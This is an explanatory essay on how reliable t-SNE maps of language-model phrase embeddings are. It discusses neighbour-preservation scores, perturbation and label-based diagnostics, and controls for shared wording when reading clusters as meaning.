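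Stability varied greatly between datasets. For a dataset of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters and outliers changed from run to run. Two researchers using identical settings could have reached different conclusions about how many clusters the data contain.

With points from a single bell-shaped cloud, by contrast, the maps showed dense and sparse areas that the cloud doesn't have, in almost the same places every time. Nylund and colleagues aligned 1,000 maps and took each point's median position, and the result was nearly identical to a single run. A careful researcher who repeated the run and saw no change could easily conclude that the dense areas were real.

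The likely reason is that every run used the same sample, and a new seed doesn't remove that sample's chance clumps. Repeating the run is an even weaker test when t-SNE starts from PCA, because the result then no longer depends on a seed, as Kobak and Berens note, so the repeated maps are practically identical.

A better test changes the data slightly. Nylund and colleagues either added random noise or left out some of the points, then took the median of the resulting maps. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patterns with little effect on the average quality scores. With more noise, or with points left out, the median maps preserved close neighbours less well but generally did better on several measures of clusters and large-scale arrangement. If a pattern survives 25% noise, that is therefore evidence about broad groups rather than about which phrases are immediate neighbours.

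A researcher could remake a phrase map with a different tenth of the phrases left out each time, or with a new sample. If a patch of country names appears again with mostly different countries, an accident of the original sample can't explain it. The patch could still reflect wording that country phrases share, which changing the sample doesn't remove.

Readers would also benefit from seeing how much positions vary between runs. Nylund and colleagues tried five kinds of display but haven't yet tested which best prevents misreadings. One draws an ellipse around each point's average position to show how far the point moved between runs. If "law school" had a large ellipse and "the Czech Republic" a small one, readers would know to trust the position of "law school" less.

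### Counting the neighbours that survive

Neighbour recall measures faithfulness directly. It is the average share of a phrase's k nearest neighbours in the embedding space that are still among its k nearest neighbours on the map:

R(k) = (1/nk) Σᵢ |Eₖ(i) ∩ Mₖ(i)|.

Here n is the number of phrases, Eₖ(i) is the set of phrase i's k nearest neighbours in the embedding space, and Mₖ(i) is the corresponding set on the map. The vertical bars mean the number of phrases the two sets share.

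Suppose a map has 5,000 phrases, and 6 of the 10 nearest neighbours of "law school" in the embedding space are also among its 10 nearest on the map. The recall for "law school" is then 0.6. If the dots were placed at random, each of the other 4,999 phrases would have a 10 in 4,999 chance of being among the 10 nearest, so the expected recall would be about 0.002.

Real maps often score well below 0.6. Kobak and Berens measured 0.13 on their artificial data. That is about 200 times the score expected by chance for 15,500 points, but the average point still lost almost nine of its ten neighbours. PCA's score rounded to 0.00. As with the maps of cells, a map that scores this low can still show the correct groups, but its individual neighbours are not reliable.

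De Bodt and colleagues warn that such scores are useful for comparing maps but hard to interpret on their own, because the best score a flat map of the data could achieve is usually unknown. A researcher can at least report the chance level and the score of a PCA plot of the same phrases. They also need to state the number of neighbours, because chance recall rises from 0.002 for 10 neighbours to 0.02 for 100.

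PCA and duplicate embeddings can both distort the result. If a researcher first used PCA to shorten the embeddings from 1,000 numbers to 50, comparing the map with the shortened vectors tests only the t-SNE step and misses any neighbours lost in the PCA step. Duplicates matter because if more than ten phrases share one embedding, the choice of ten "nearest" neighbours is arbitrary. This happened for Cho and colleagues with phrases that differed only in unknown words. It's better to remove duplicates before calculating recall.

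### Intruders and lost neighbours

Because both lists have the same length, each lost neighbour is replaced by an intruder, a phrase that is among the k nearest on the map but not in the embedding space. Recall is the same whichever phrases intrude, but an intruder that was the eleventh-nearest phrase in the embedding space does much less harm than one that was far away.

Trustworthiness takes this into account by penalising each intruder according to its rank:

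Trustworthiness, T(k), measures how well the map avoids placing phrases close together when they are far apart in the original embedding space. For a map of n phrases, T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k), where j runs over the intruders near phrase i, and r(i, j) is the rank of j among i's neighbors in the original space, with the nearest ranked 1. Intruders are phrases that are among i's k nearest neighbors on the map but not in the original space.

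The rank r(i, j) is 1 if j is phrase i's nearest neighbour in the embedding space, 2 if it is the next nearest, and so on. The factor in front scales the total so that T is 1 when there are no intruders and 0 when every phrase's k nearest neighbours on the map are the k phrases furthest from it in the embedding space. This scaling works when k is less than half the number of phrases.

Continuity applies the same penalty to lost neighbours, using their ranks on the map:

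C(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (s(i, j) − k), where j runs over the neighbours that phrase i has lost.

Here s(i, j) is the rank of j among the dots nearest to i. Both measures go back to work by Kaski and colleagues in 2003 on maps of gene activity.

In the example of "law school", with 5,000 phrases and four intruders among the ten nearest dots, the largest possible penalty for one phrase is 10 × 9,969 / 2 = 49,845. The phrase's contribution to trustworthiness depends on where the intruders came from:

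| Ranks of the four intruders in the embedding space | Recall | Total penalty | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 14 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.9998 |
| 500 to 503 | 0.6 | 1,966 | 0.96 |
| 2,500 to 2,503 | 0.6 | 9,966 | 0.80 |
| 4,996 to 4,999 | 0.6 | 19,950 | 0.60 |

A trustworthiness of 0.96 could mean that four of the ten dots closest to "the Czech Republic" are of the wrong kind. If the 199 phrases nearest to it in the embedding space were the other country names in a sample, an intruder ranked 500th would be well outside that group. Random positions give a trustworthiness of about 0.5, not 0, so high scores are easier to get than with recall.

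Trustworthiness is the more relevant measure when someone argues from clusters on the map, and continuity is more relevant when a critic argues from scattered phrases. A low t-SNE error doesn't remove the need to measure trustworthiness, because t-SNE only lightly penalises placing phrases close together when their embeddings are far apart.

None of these scores can show whether a gap is too wide, because they use only the order of the distances. A map therefore gets exactly the same recall, trustworthiness and continuity for the "impostor" data of Bergam and colleagues as for the original. A claim that countries are strongly separated from durations needs a measurement in the embedding space, such as a silhouette score.

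### Checking individual phrases

A single score for a map can't show which parts of it are wrong. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) is an interactive tool that shows several kinds of information about each point on a t-SNE map. One view shows how crowded a point's surroundings are in the original space, which can't be read from the sizes of clusters on the map. Another shows the remaining cost, which is the t-SNE error left at each point.

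The tool by Chatzimparmpas and colleagues also shows how well the map preserves the neighbours of each point or selected group, using the Jaccard distance. It compares a phrase's neighbours in the embedding with its neighbours on the map, and equals 1 minus the share of phrases on either list that appear on both. If each list has 10 phrases and they share 6, they contain 14 different phrases between them, so the distance is 1 − 6/14 = 0.57. It is sensible to check this alongside the remaining cost, because a phrase wrongly placed among the neighbours may add little to that cost. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues left an important problem for future work, which is how to recognise clusters that t-SNE produces from random data.

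Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, test a map by asking how it would change if one embedding were slightly different. They keep the other points fixed and calculate the best position for the one that changed. This shortcut assumes that one point hardly affects the rest, which they checked by deleting points and redrawing maps. With 5,000 points, the map changed by about 3% to 4% of its overall size.

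In one experiment, researchers drew 500 points from two overlapping clouds and moved an extra point steadily from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. When the point was nearly halfway, moving it another 1% of the distance made its best position on the map jump from one cluster to the other. A phrase such as "two weeks in Japan" might have an embedding midway between durations and countries, and t-SNE could then place it well inside one group, with no sign that it was almost as close to the other.

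Liu and colleagues use a perturbation score to find such points. It measures how far a point moves on the map after a moderate change to its embedding along the directions in which the data vary most. They tested it on an image-recognition network's features for pictures of objects and, as a deliberate mismatch, pictures of textures. t-SNE placed some textures inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and cars. A misplaced texture scored higher than a genuine member of the same cluster about three times out of four, compared with half the time by chance. The score can help identify doubtful points, but a point with a low score may still be misplaced.

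They also define a singularity score for a different fault, the small false clusters that appear when perplexity is too low. t-SNE places each dot where moving it slightly would increase the map's error. If the error barely rises in some direction, a tiny change in the embedding can move the dot a long way. The score is 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the error curves around the dot, so less curvature gives a higher score.

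At low perplexity, high singularity scores appeared all over the maps. As perplexity rose, the highest scores fell quickly and then levelled off, and the remaining high scores were mostly at the edges of clusters. Liu and colleagues recommend a perplexity near the point where these scores level off. On one set of mouse brain cells, this gave 95, while three other diagnostic methods gave 10 or 145. The maps at 95 and 145 preserved neighbourhoods almost equally well, with scores of 0.41 and 0.42.

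Calculating singularity scores for 5,000 images took 16 seconds on a laptop. Perturbation scores took 35 seconds per point, or about two days for all 5,000, but two shortcuts reduced this to an average of 0.47 seconds per point, or about 40 minutes in total. Computing time is therefore no longer a good reason to omit such checks from a map of ordinary size.

### When an expected cluster is missing

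Suppose a researcher expects the country names to form one cluster, but the map scatters them. The affinities may not have connected the names, or t-SNE may have connected them but arranged the dots badly. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) distinguish these cases in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* by testing the affinities before t-SNE draws the map.

They link two phrases if their affinity is among the strongest ones that together make up 90% of the total. They then calculate two scores for each phrase from labels such as "country" and "duration". Label precision is the share of the phrase's linked affinity that goes to phrases with the same label. Label recall is

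number of linked phrases with the same label / (that number + number of missing phrases).

In the strict version of recall, a phrase is missing if it has the same label as the phrase being tested but no direct link to it. In the looser version, it is missing only if no chain of links through phrases with that label connects the two. If "the Czech Republic" has links to 36 of the 199 other country names, and they receive 95% of its linked affinity, its label precision is 0.95. Its strict recall is 36/199, or 0.18. If chains of country names connect it to all the others, its looser recall is 1.

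If the label scores are low, the affinities don't contain the expected group at that perplexity, and no arrangement of the dots should be expected to show it. If the scores are high but the group is scattered on the map, the fault is probably in the arrangement. Van der Hoorn and colleagues found such a fault in a UMAP map of 19,029 nerve fibres from a brain. One class had very high looser recall but appeared in two parts, with another class between them. In a second run with the same settings, the two parts appeared together.

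You can also use the scores to tell when perplexity is the problem. For three well-separated clusters of 50 points each, label precision was perfect at a perplexity of 2, but recall was very low and the map broke each cluster into fragments. At a perplexity of 5, chains of links held each cluster together. At 149, precision fell to 0.37 because most of the affinity went to points in other clusters.

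No single perplexity suited every class of nerve fibre. A perplexity of 606 worked best overall, but one class needed 1,331 before links connected all its members, and at that value some other classes moved closer together. A phrase map with a few large categories and many small ones could have the same problem.

These scores depend on labels, so the test can become circular. If a researcher tries hundreds of perplexities and keeps the one that best separates countries from durations, the separation on the final map is partly a result of the search. A fairer test would choose the perplexity using half of the categories and then check whether the other half also form groups.

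The labels can also fail to match the groups in the data. In a set of 735 recordings of human activity with six labels, van der Hoorn and colleagues found that the links suggested about three groups instead of six. Similarly, a researcher who labels countries and cities separately might find that the model's embeddings group them together as places.

### Averages and enlarged regions

A good average recall is especially weak evidence when a paper prints only a few enlarged regions of its map, as Cho and colleagues did. Suppose that three enlarged views contain 150 of 5,000 phrases, and that recall is 0.05 in those views and 0.41 everywhere else. The average for the whole map is still 0.40, so a reader could hardly tell from it that the only legible parts of the map are the least faithful.

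The remedy is to calculate the scores separately for each enlarged region. For a claim about groups, it also helps to count how many of each phrase's ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space are in the same region of the map. In a region of 50 phrases, the average would be about 0.1 by chance. If it is 7, the region corresponds to a real neighbourhood, even if t-SNE has shuffled the phrases within it and recall is low.

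Whether a low count means the patch is misleading depends on which neighbours are missing. If the missing neighbours of "the Czech Republic" are country names that t-SNE placed elsewhere, the map has split a real group. If they are mostly durations or phrases with no common subject, the patch itself is misleading.

### What a published map should report

De Bodt and colleagues recommend that authors state their software and settings, describe what else they tried, and give a measure of quality if a map is important to their argument. For a map of phrase embeddings, a useful report would include:

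- the model, layer and pooling method, and how the authors chose the phrases and handled duplicates
- the distance measure, and any use of PCA to shorten the embeddings
- the software version, perplexity, learning rate, starting positions and seed, with the other values tried
- neighbour recall and trustworthiness, with the number of neighbours, the chance level and the scores of a PCA plot
- the same scores for every enlarged region, and how the authors chose the regions
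- how many phrases of each named category lie outside its enlarged region
- further maps made with other perplexities and with some phrases left out
- the embeddings and code, so that readers can repeat the tests

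## Whether phrases that lie close together share a meaning

Even a map that preserved every neighbour would show only which phrases have similar vectors, not why. The phrases may have related meanings, or they may share words, a grammatical pattern or a length. Phrases that are alike in these ways often have related meanings too, so a cluster usually has several possible explanations.

### Seven clusters of questions

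CLEVR pairs computer-drawn pictures of coloured shapes with questions generated by a program from templates. Saqur and Deshpande (2020), in *CLEVR Parser*, embedded questions from seven templates and drew a t-SNE map on which the questions from each template formed a tight cluster. They described such clusters as capturing semantic similarity.

A template might produce "How many red cubes are there?" and "How many blue spheres are there?" Both questions ask for a count, so putting them together can be defended as grouping by meaning. But they also share their grammar, their length and four of their six words, so the map could look the same if the embeddings recorded only the frame "How many … are there?"

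A reworded question would help separate these explanations. "What number of red cubes does the picture show?" always has the same answer as the first question but comes from a different template. If the first question's embedding were closer to this one's than to that of the question about blue spheres, meaning would matter more than the template. Colouring the points by template can't test this, because questions from one template are alike in both form and purpose.

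Saqur and Deshpande also mapped training and test questions, which formed two separate clusters, and called the two sets semantically different. But the questions could also have separated because they differed in typical length or vocabulary.

### How close wording alone can bring two phrases

A model could give each word a vector of length 1, at right angles to the vectors of all other words, so that every word is equally unlike every other. If a phrase's embedding is the average of its word vectors, two phrases of n distinct words each that share m words have a cosine similarity of m/n.

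| Pair | Words in common | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| the past few days / the last two weeks | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| the past few days / the first few pages | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| law school / legal education | none | 0 |
| law school / law firm | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| at the end of the / at the top of the | 4 of 5 | 0.86 |

(The last cosine is 6/7 rather than 4/5 because "the" occurs twice.)

This model has no information about meaning, but it would still tightly cluster phrases with the pattern "at the … of the". Cho and colleagues' phrase table contains many such phrases, so shared function words could explain some of the grouping they called syntactic. The model also puts "the past few days" closer to a phrase about pages than to another length of time. A trained model would give "days" and "weeks" similar vectors, which could reverse that order, but a map doesn't show how much of the closeness comes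 from shared words and how much from learned meaning.

Phrase length can also affect distance, because averaging draws long phrases towards the middle of the space. In the imaginary model, two unrelated two-word phrases are 1 apart in Euclidean distance, while two unrelated eight-word phrases are 0.5 apart. The cosine is 0 in both cases, so using cosine removes this effect.

*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) compares "red ball" with rewordings such as "color of ball is red", and uses "color of door is green" as a baseline. The baseline has the same grammatical pattern as the rewording, so a difference in how close the two are to "red ball" can't come from grammar alone. It could still come from the words "red" and "ball", which only the rewording shares with the original phrase.

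Word frequency is another possible cause, since training adjusts the vectors of common words much more often than those of rare ones, but the evidence for it here is limited. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much more a shared word contributes to similarity than a shared meaning does, and found that this difference correlated only weakly with word frequency (0.15). That result doesn't show whether phrases made of rare words tend to cluster, so it's still worth comparing the word frequencies of phrases inside and outside a cluster.

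### When a few dimensions dominate the cosine

Some dimensions of a transformer's embeddings can have very large values for nearly every sentence, and these can distort cosine similarity. For example, in Jurafsky and Martin's word counts, "digital" is much closer by cosine to "information" than to "cherry". If we add a fourth number, 100,000, to each word's vector, the cosine of "digital" becomes 0.99960 with "information" and 0.99971 with "cherry", so "cherry" is now closer.

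The fourth number is the same for all three words, so it can't help tell them apart. But it makes all the vectors point in almost the same direction, and the tiny differences that remain depend mostly on straight-line distance. This brings back the problem that cosine was supposed to solve.

To guard against this, *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) standardised each dimension before calculating cosines, by subtracting that dimension's average over a large set of sentences and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, subtracting the average turns the fourth number into 0 for every word, which restores the original order.

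A dimension with the same value for every phrase doesn't affect Euclidean distance, but one with large values that vary for reasons unrelated to meaning can distort both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Standardising reduces this problem, but it also gives a dimension that barely varies as much weight as an informative one. A researcher can draw the map with raw and with standardised embeddings, and be suspicious of any cluster that appears only with the raw ones.

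### Human ratings when the words are the same

Yu and Ettinger tested how much models' agreement with human judgments depends on words the phrases share. They used the base versions of the transformers BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, XLNet and XLM-RoBERTa. They calculated the cosine between the two embeddings in each of BiRD's 3,345 phrase pairs, then correlated these cosines with the human ratings. They did this for every layer and for five ways of getting a phrase embedding.

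On the full dataset, averaging the token vectors gave the strongest correlations with human similarity ratings. But people tend to rate phrases that share words as similar, and the averaged vectors of such phrases also tend to be close, so the correlation could be strong even if the vectors only encode which words each phrase contains.

Yu and Ettinger therefore repeated the test on the 410 pairs in which both phrases have the same words in reverse order, such as "law school" and "school law". Word overlap is the same for every pair, so it can't help predict which pairs people consider similar. The correlations fell sharply for every model, often to about zero, and averages no longer did best. The special marker's vector did comparatively well in the later layers of RoBERTa and DistilBERT.

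Two-word phrases are unusual input for these models, so Yu and Ettinger also placed them in sentences from Wikipedia. On the reversed pairs, XLM-RoBERTa's averages had shown no correlation with the ratings, but with the added context they had the highest correlation of any model. That correlation was still below 0.3, so the cosines accounted for less than 9% of the variation in the ratings.

The reversed pairs are a hard test because averaging fixed word vectors gives both phrases the same embedding. Any useful difference has to come from how each word's vector changes with its position and the words around it. Some reversals, such as "person average", are also hardly English, and it isn't clear how raters interpret them. With 410 pairs, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.05 in either direction. The results are good evidence that these embeddings missed most of what changes when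 the words swap places, but they don't show that phrases close together on a map are usually unrelated. For example, a map that placed "school law" next to "law school" would still be grouping phrases on the same topic.

Cosine might also have been too simple a measure to find the information. To check, Yu and Ettinger trained a small neural network to decide from two phrase embeddings whether the phrases were paraphrases. It was very accurate on 13,050 ordinary pairs, where the non-paraphrases were random phrases that would seldom share a word. They then tested 11,770 pairs in which exactly half the words overlapped. For example, "communication infrastructure" was paired with "telecommunications infrastructure" as a paraphrase and with "data infrastructure" as a non-paraphrase. Accuracy fell to slightly above the 50% expected by chance, and the best result with sentence context was only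 about 60%.

The models did well on another test, which required them to distinguish senses of a verb by placing "horse ran" closer to "gallop" and "color ran" closer to "dissolve". But "horse" is associated with "gallop" whatever verb follows it, so a model could succeed without combining the two words. The test also had only 16 pairings, too few for Yu and Ettinger to apply the same controls.

### Training on paraphrases that share no words

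Wang, Thompson and Iyyer (2021), in *Phrase-BERT*, tried to reduce this dependence on wording by training BERT further. They took 100,000 phrases from Wikipedia and used a language model to paraphrase each one without reusing any of its content words. For example, "complete control" became "full power of the system". To get an unrelated phrase, they replaced one word of the original at random and paraphrased the result, which in this case gave "no change to the water level".

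For each original phrase p, paraphrase p⁺ and unrelated phrase p⁻, training reduced the loss

J = max(0, 1 − |p − p⁻| + |p − p⁺|),

where the bars mean the distance between two embeddings. The loss is 0 once the unrelated phrase is at least 1 unit further away than the paraphrase. Since neither phrase shares content words with the original, the model can't reduce the loss by matching words. Wang and colleagues also trained it to place phrases near passages from books in which they occur, with the phrase itself hidden.

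The table compares the result with those of three other models. The first column shows the correlation with human ratings in BiRD, and the others show the percentage accuracy of a classifier trained to recognise paraphrases.

| Model | Human ratings | Paraphrases, ordinary pairs | Paraphrases, overlap controlled | Longer pairs with nearly the same words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe averages | 0.560 | 47.2 | 44.2 | 50.0 |
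| BERT | 0.444 | 86.2 | 60.1 | 50.0 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.687 | 95.8 | 64.2 | 50.0 |
| Phrase-BERT | 0.688 | 97.6 | 68.0 | 58.9 |

Phrase-BERT and Sentence-BERT agree with the human ratings equally well, and the clearest differences appear only in the two controlled tests. An ordinary correlation with human ratings is therefore a poor test of whether a model relies on wording. On the longer pairs, some of which differ only in the order of "basic" and "variable", every model except Phrase-BERT was at chance. Phrase-BERT did better only when Wang and colleagues combined both kinds of training.

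These gains support the reply that training can reduce reliance on shared words, but the remaining errors are large. The classifier may also use information that has little effect on distance. A map uses only distances, so better classification doesn't guarantee better neighbours.

Wang and colleagues also looked at the neighbours directly. For "pulls the trigger", the nearest neighbours in BERT included "pulled the trigger" and "squeezed the trigger", while in Phrase-BERT they included "picks up his gun" and "takes aim". Phrase-BERT's neighbours are more varied in wording but not clearly closer in meaning to the original phrase. "Pulled the trigger" describes the same action in the past tense, while "takes aim" describes an earlier step in the same event.

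The difference was also smaller across many phrases. Sentence-BERT scored 51.1 and Phrase-BERT 47.6 on a measure of how much text a phrase shares with its ten nearest neighbours. In both models, the neighbours still shared much of their text with the original phrase.

### Tests on larger language models

Yu and Ettinger's models are small by current standards, but more recent tests cover larger language models and models trained to produce embeddings. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) used sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that repeats much of the original wording but means something else. For the original "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and the distractor changes "inside" to "outside".

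A model succeeds if the original and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the three distances were in random order, it would succeed one third of the time, so a lower rate would mean that repeated wording skews the comparison toward the wrong answer.

Rizwan and colleagues tested every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with and without training to follow instructions, and two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a KaLM model based on Gemma 3. The CounterFact dataset provided 125,000 comparisons between short statements about people, places and things, and the SugarCrepe++ dataset provided 4,752 sets of image captions like those about the motorcycle.

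The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, but this is weaker evidence for meaning than it seems. In one example, the original is "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to", and the distractor is about Andrew Durante. The paraphrase shares three words with the original and the distractor shares only two, so counting shared words would also pick the paraphrase.

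The captions were much harder. The embedding models did best when the distractor changed the main object, but struggled when it changed only a property, such as whether boxes were open or closed, or a relation, such as inside or outside. Training for semantic similarity had reduced the influence of wording without removing it. One possible reason is that such training often contrasts a paraphrase with a text about something else entirely, as Phrase-BERT's did, so a model can do well in training without representing small differences in meaning.

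What a reader can conclude from a map depends on what "related" means. The two motorcycle captions describe the same objects, so a cluster containing both could fairly be described as being about parked motorcycles. But it couldn't support the claim that the model groups texts because they say the same thing.

The choice of layer also matters. Rizwan and colleagues found that distractors caused the most errors around the middle of the models, where a simple linear classifier was also least able to recover the exact words. So a layer that stores less information about individual words does not necessarily group texts better by meaning. Later layers were generally better, though not always the last one.

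Denning and colleagues tested how grammar affects similarity. They wrote 94 simple sentences and made four variants of each. For "The lawyer saved the author", the two most important variants were "The author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the meaning but changes the grammar, and "The author saved the lawyer", which keeps the grammar but reverses the roles. Both begin with "The author", so a model that grouped sentences by their first words, as Olah's map suggested, should not consistently place either one closer to the original.

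One study compared the similarities between sentence embeddings from BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon with similarity ratings from 117 people. People's ratings reflected who did what to whom. The embedding similarities reflected the grammar of the sentences, but not whether the roles were the same or reversed. Averaging the token vectors instead of using a single token gave qualitatively similar results. Sutskever and colleagues had claimed that changing a sentence from active to passive makes fairly little difference to its embedding. These results suggest that the claim doesn't carry over to transformers.

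The passive sentence also adds "was" and "by", so this comparison alone can't fully separate grammar from wording. In the imaginary model that only averages words, the passive has a cosine of 0.88 with the original, while the sentence with reversed roles has a cosine of 1. Denning and colleagues reached the same general conclusion in a second experiment, which covered a much wider range of grammatical constructions.

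Some of the models' attention heads, the components that control which tokens influence one another, reliably distinguished the roles regardless of grammar. The models could therefore extract the information, even though it had little effect on the overall similarity of the embeddings. If "The lawyer saved the author" appears next to "The author saved the lawyer" on a map, a critic can't conclude that the model doesn't represent the difference.

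Ait Hou and Hwa compared the effects of a shared word and a shared meaning by varying them separately. They used 407 nouns and verbs with at least two meanings, such as "bank", in sentences that people had labelled with the intended sense. This gave four kinds of pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | financial "bank" / financial "bank" | financial "bank" / river "bank" |
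| **Different word** | financial "bank" / "lender" | financial "bank" / an unrelated word |

In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, pairs with the same word but different meanings were more similar than pairs with different words but the same meaning. For the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively. The difference is about 45% of the gap between pairs that share both word and meaning and pairs that share neither.

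These are similarities between patterns of activity inside the model at a single word, so they don't directly measure phrase embeddings. But they show that the effect of a shared word can persist in a larger model given a full sentence of context. In GPT-2, the effect weakened in later layers but didn't disappear.

Ait Hou and Hwa also found that a small number of directions accounted for much of this effect. They compared the average activity for a word with that for its synonyms, and used PCA to find the directions in which the two differed most. In GPT-2 and Pythia-1B, removing 20 of these directions, at most 1% of the total, reduced the advantage of shared words by 37% to 51%, and removing 50 reversed it. A researcher could try something similar on phrase embeddings and check whether a cluster survives, although the removed directions may also contain some information about meaning.

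The evidence for single words is more favourable. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 language models with people's similarity judgments on sets of three words, and found that even small models could match human levels of agreement. Different single words have no whole word in common, so lexical overlap can't explain this result. It suggests that distances between embeddings can reflect meaning well, and that the difficulty with phrases comes partly from how models combine words.

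### Giving a cluster a name

People usually decide what a cluster means by reading some of its phrases and looking for a common theme. The theme they find can depend on which texts they included. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) with individual dimensions of BERT's sentence embeddings, which they call neurons.

Researchers found the ten sentences with the highest values for each neuron and looked for a pattern. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meanings of songs. Among sentences from one Wikipedia dataset, the top sentences were about historical events and began with dates. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie. Someone who looked at only one of these collections could have confidently given the neuron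 a misleading name.

This was common. Across four collections totaling 624,712 sentences, the average neuron examined had 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions in the embedding space seemed meaningful about as often as neurons did. Two annotators both found a pattern in 82% of cases for directions and 80% for neurons.

The annotators also examined 29 sets of ten sentences picked at random. Both found a pattern in four sets (14%), and only one of them did in another 38%. At the 14% rate, a researcher who inspected 20 random groups would expect to find a pattern in about three. The earlier calculation, that ten random phrases would almost never all be country names, gave a much lower chance because it fixed the category in advance and required all ten to match. These annotators could count any shared property, including wording or length, and needed only three matching sentences.

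Bolukbasi and colleagues traced most of the patterns to small groups of similar sentences that were close together in the embedding space. A t-SNE map is designed to show such groups, which gives clusters one advantage over neurons here. The results support the idea that neighbours tend to have something in common, but choosing one shared property and treating it as what the model represents is doubtful.

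A cluster containing "the United Kingdom", "the Czech Republic" and "the Netherlands" looks like a cluster of countries. If the researcher adds "the European Union", "the Supreme Court" and "the World Bank" to the sample and they land in the same place, a better description might be "institutions" or "names that begin with 'the'". The researcher couldn't distinguish these possibilities with the original sample because it contained only the countries.

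When a map mixes phrases from different sources, such as news reports and novels, a patch could also reflect the source of the phrases more than their subject. Bolukbasi and colleagues made a UMAP map of their four collections, and each collection formed a distinct cluster.

A better procedure is to define the cluster's name, then collect new phrases from another source, including some that fit the name but have unusual wording and others that have the usual wording but don't fit. Several people should label the phrases without knowing which cluster each one falls in. Including random groups, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, also helps because people differ in how readily they see patterns. One of their six annotators recorded an average of 1.6 patterns for each set of sentences, and another recorded 0.56.

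### Comparing neighbours with matched candidates

Once the phrases have category labels, a researcher can test whether closeness in the embedding space reflects more than shared words. The researcher compares a phrase's nearest neighbours with other phrases that share just as many words with it. If the neighbours belong to its category more often than the other phrases do, word overlap alone doesn't explain the grouping.

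For n phrases with k neighbours each, the average excess is

excess = (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ (s(i, j) − m(i, j)), where j runs over the k nearest neighbours of phrase i in the embedding space.

Here s(i, j) is 1 if phrases i and j belong to the same category and 0 if they don't. The value m(i, j) is the fraction of phrases in i's category among all those that share as many words with i as j does.

Suppose that a collection has 5,000 phrases, and that the category of "law school" is educational institutions. Forty phrases share exactly one word with it, such as "drama school" and "law firm", and 24 of these (60%) are educational institutions. Of the thousands that share no word with it, 2% are. The table shows the ten nearest neighbours of "law school" in two invented models:

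| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours sharing one word | 6, including 5 institutions | 10, including 6 institutions |
| Neighbours sharing no words | 4, including 3 institutions | none |
| Institutions among the neighbours | 80% | 60% |
| Share expected from the overlap | 37% | 60% |
| Excess | 43 points | 0 |

For Model A, the expected share is (6 × 60% + 4 × 2%)/10, or about 37%. Both models' neighbours include a much larger share of educational institutions than the whole collection, where the share is only about 2.5%. But Model B's neighbours do no better than a random choice among phrases that share one word with "law school", so its result gives no evidence of anything beyond word overlap.

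Matching only the number of shared words can still be too lenient. Suppose that 20 of the 40 phrases share "school" and 18 of those are institutions, while the other 20 share "law" and only six are. Suppose also that a third model's ten neighbours all contain "school" and nine are institutions. The model's excess is 30 points compared with all 40 phrases, but 0 compared with only the phrases that contain "school". Matching on the particular word is therefore better. Wang and colleagues took a similar precaution in their controlled paraphrase test, where every overlapping word appeared in both paraphrases and non-paraphrases.

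Researchers can match candidates for length, grammatical pattern and word frequency in the same way. Each extra condition leaves fewer candidates, and if a neighbour has no match except itself, s and m are equal and that neighbour contributes nothing to the result. If the collection has only a few thousand phrases, writing suitable ones may be more practical than searching for them.

A researcher can estimate how large an excess chance could produce by replacing every neighbour with a randomly chosen matched candidate, recalculating the score and repeating this 1,000 times. If the real excess is larger than nearly all of the random ones, neighbours share a category more often than the matched features would predict. The researcher has to fix the categories before anyone looks at the neighbours, or the labels may only describe the model's own groupings.

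Controlling for shared words also removes some real information about meaning, since "drama school" is similar to "law school" largely because both are schools. Neighbours can therefore be related even when the excess is 0. But a list of the words in each phrase would then have been enough to find the same category, so the cluster isn't evidence that the model represents anything more.

Even a large excess of same-category neighbours is limited evidence of shared meaning, because opposites such as "rising prices" and "falling prices" can belong to the same category. A claim that neighbours have the same meaning needs examples like the motorcycle captions, where a small change in wording changes the meaning a lot.

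## Whether training produced the grouping and whether the model uses it

If country names form a cluster in a model's embedding space, a researcher still needs to know how an untrained model would arrange the same phrases before concluding that training taught the model this category. Showing that the model uses the category when it translates or writes requires a different test, because a vector can contain information that the rest of the model doesn't use.

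### What random weights already do

Even a network with random weights gives "school" the same starting vector wherever it occurs, so phrases that share words tend to be close together. Which shared words matter most depends on the network. In a recurrent network with typical random weights, the influence of earlier words fades as the network reads later ones, so "law school" would tend to be closer to "drama school" than to "law firm". In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at "school" still contains the word's starting vector after the last layer.

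Sentences on Olah's map cluster by their first word. An untrained recurrent network would be unlikely to group them this way, so training probably produced this grouping, even though it had little to do with meaning.

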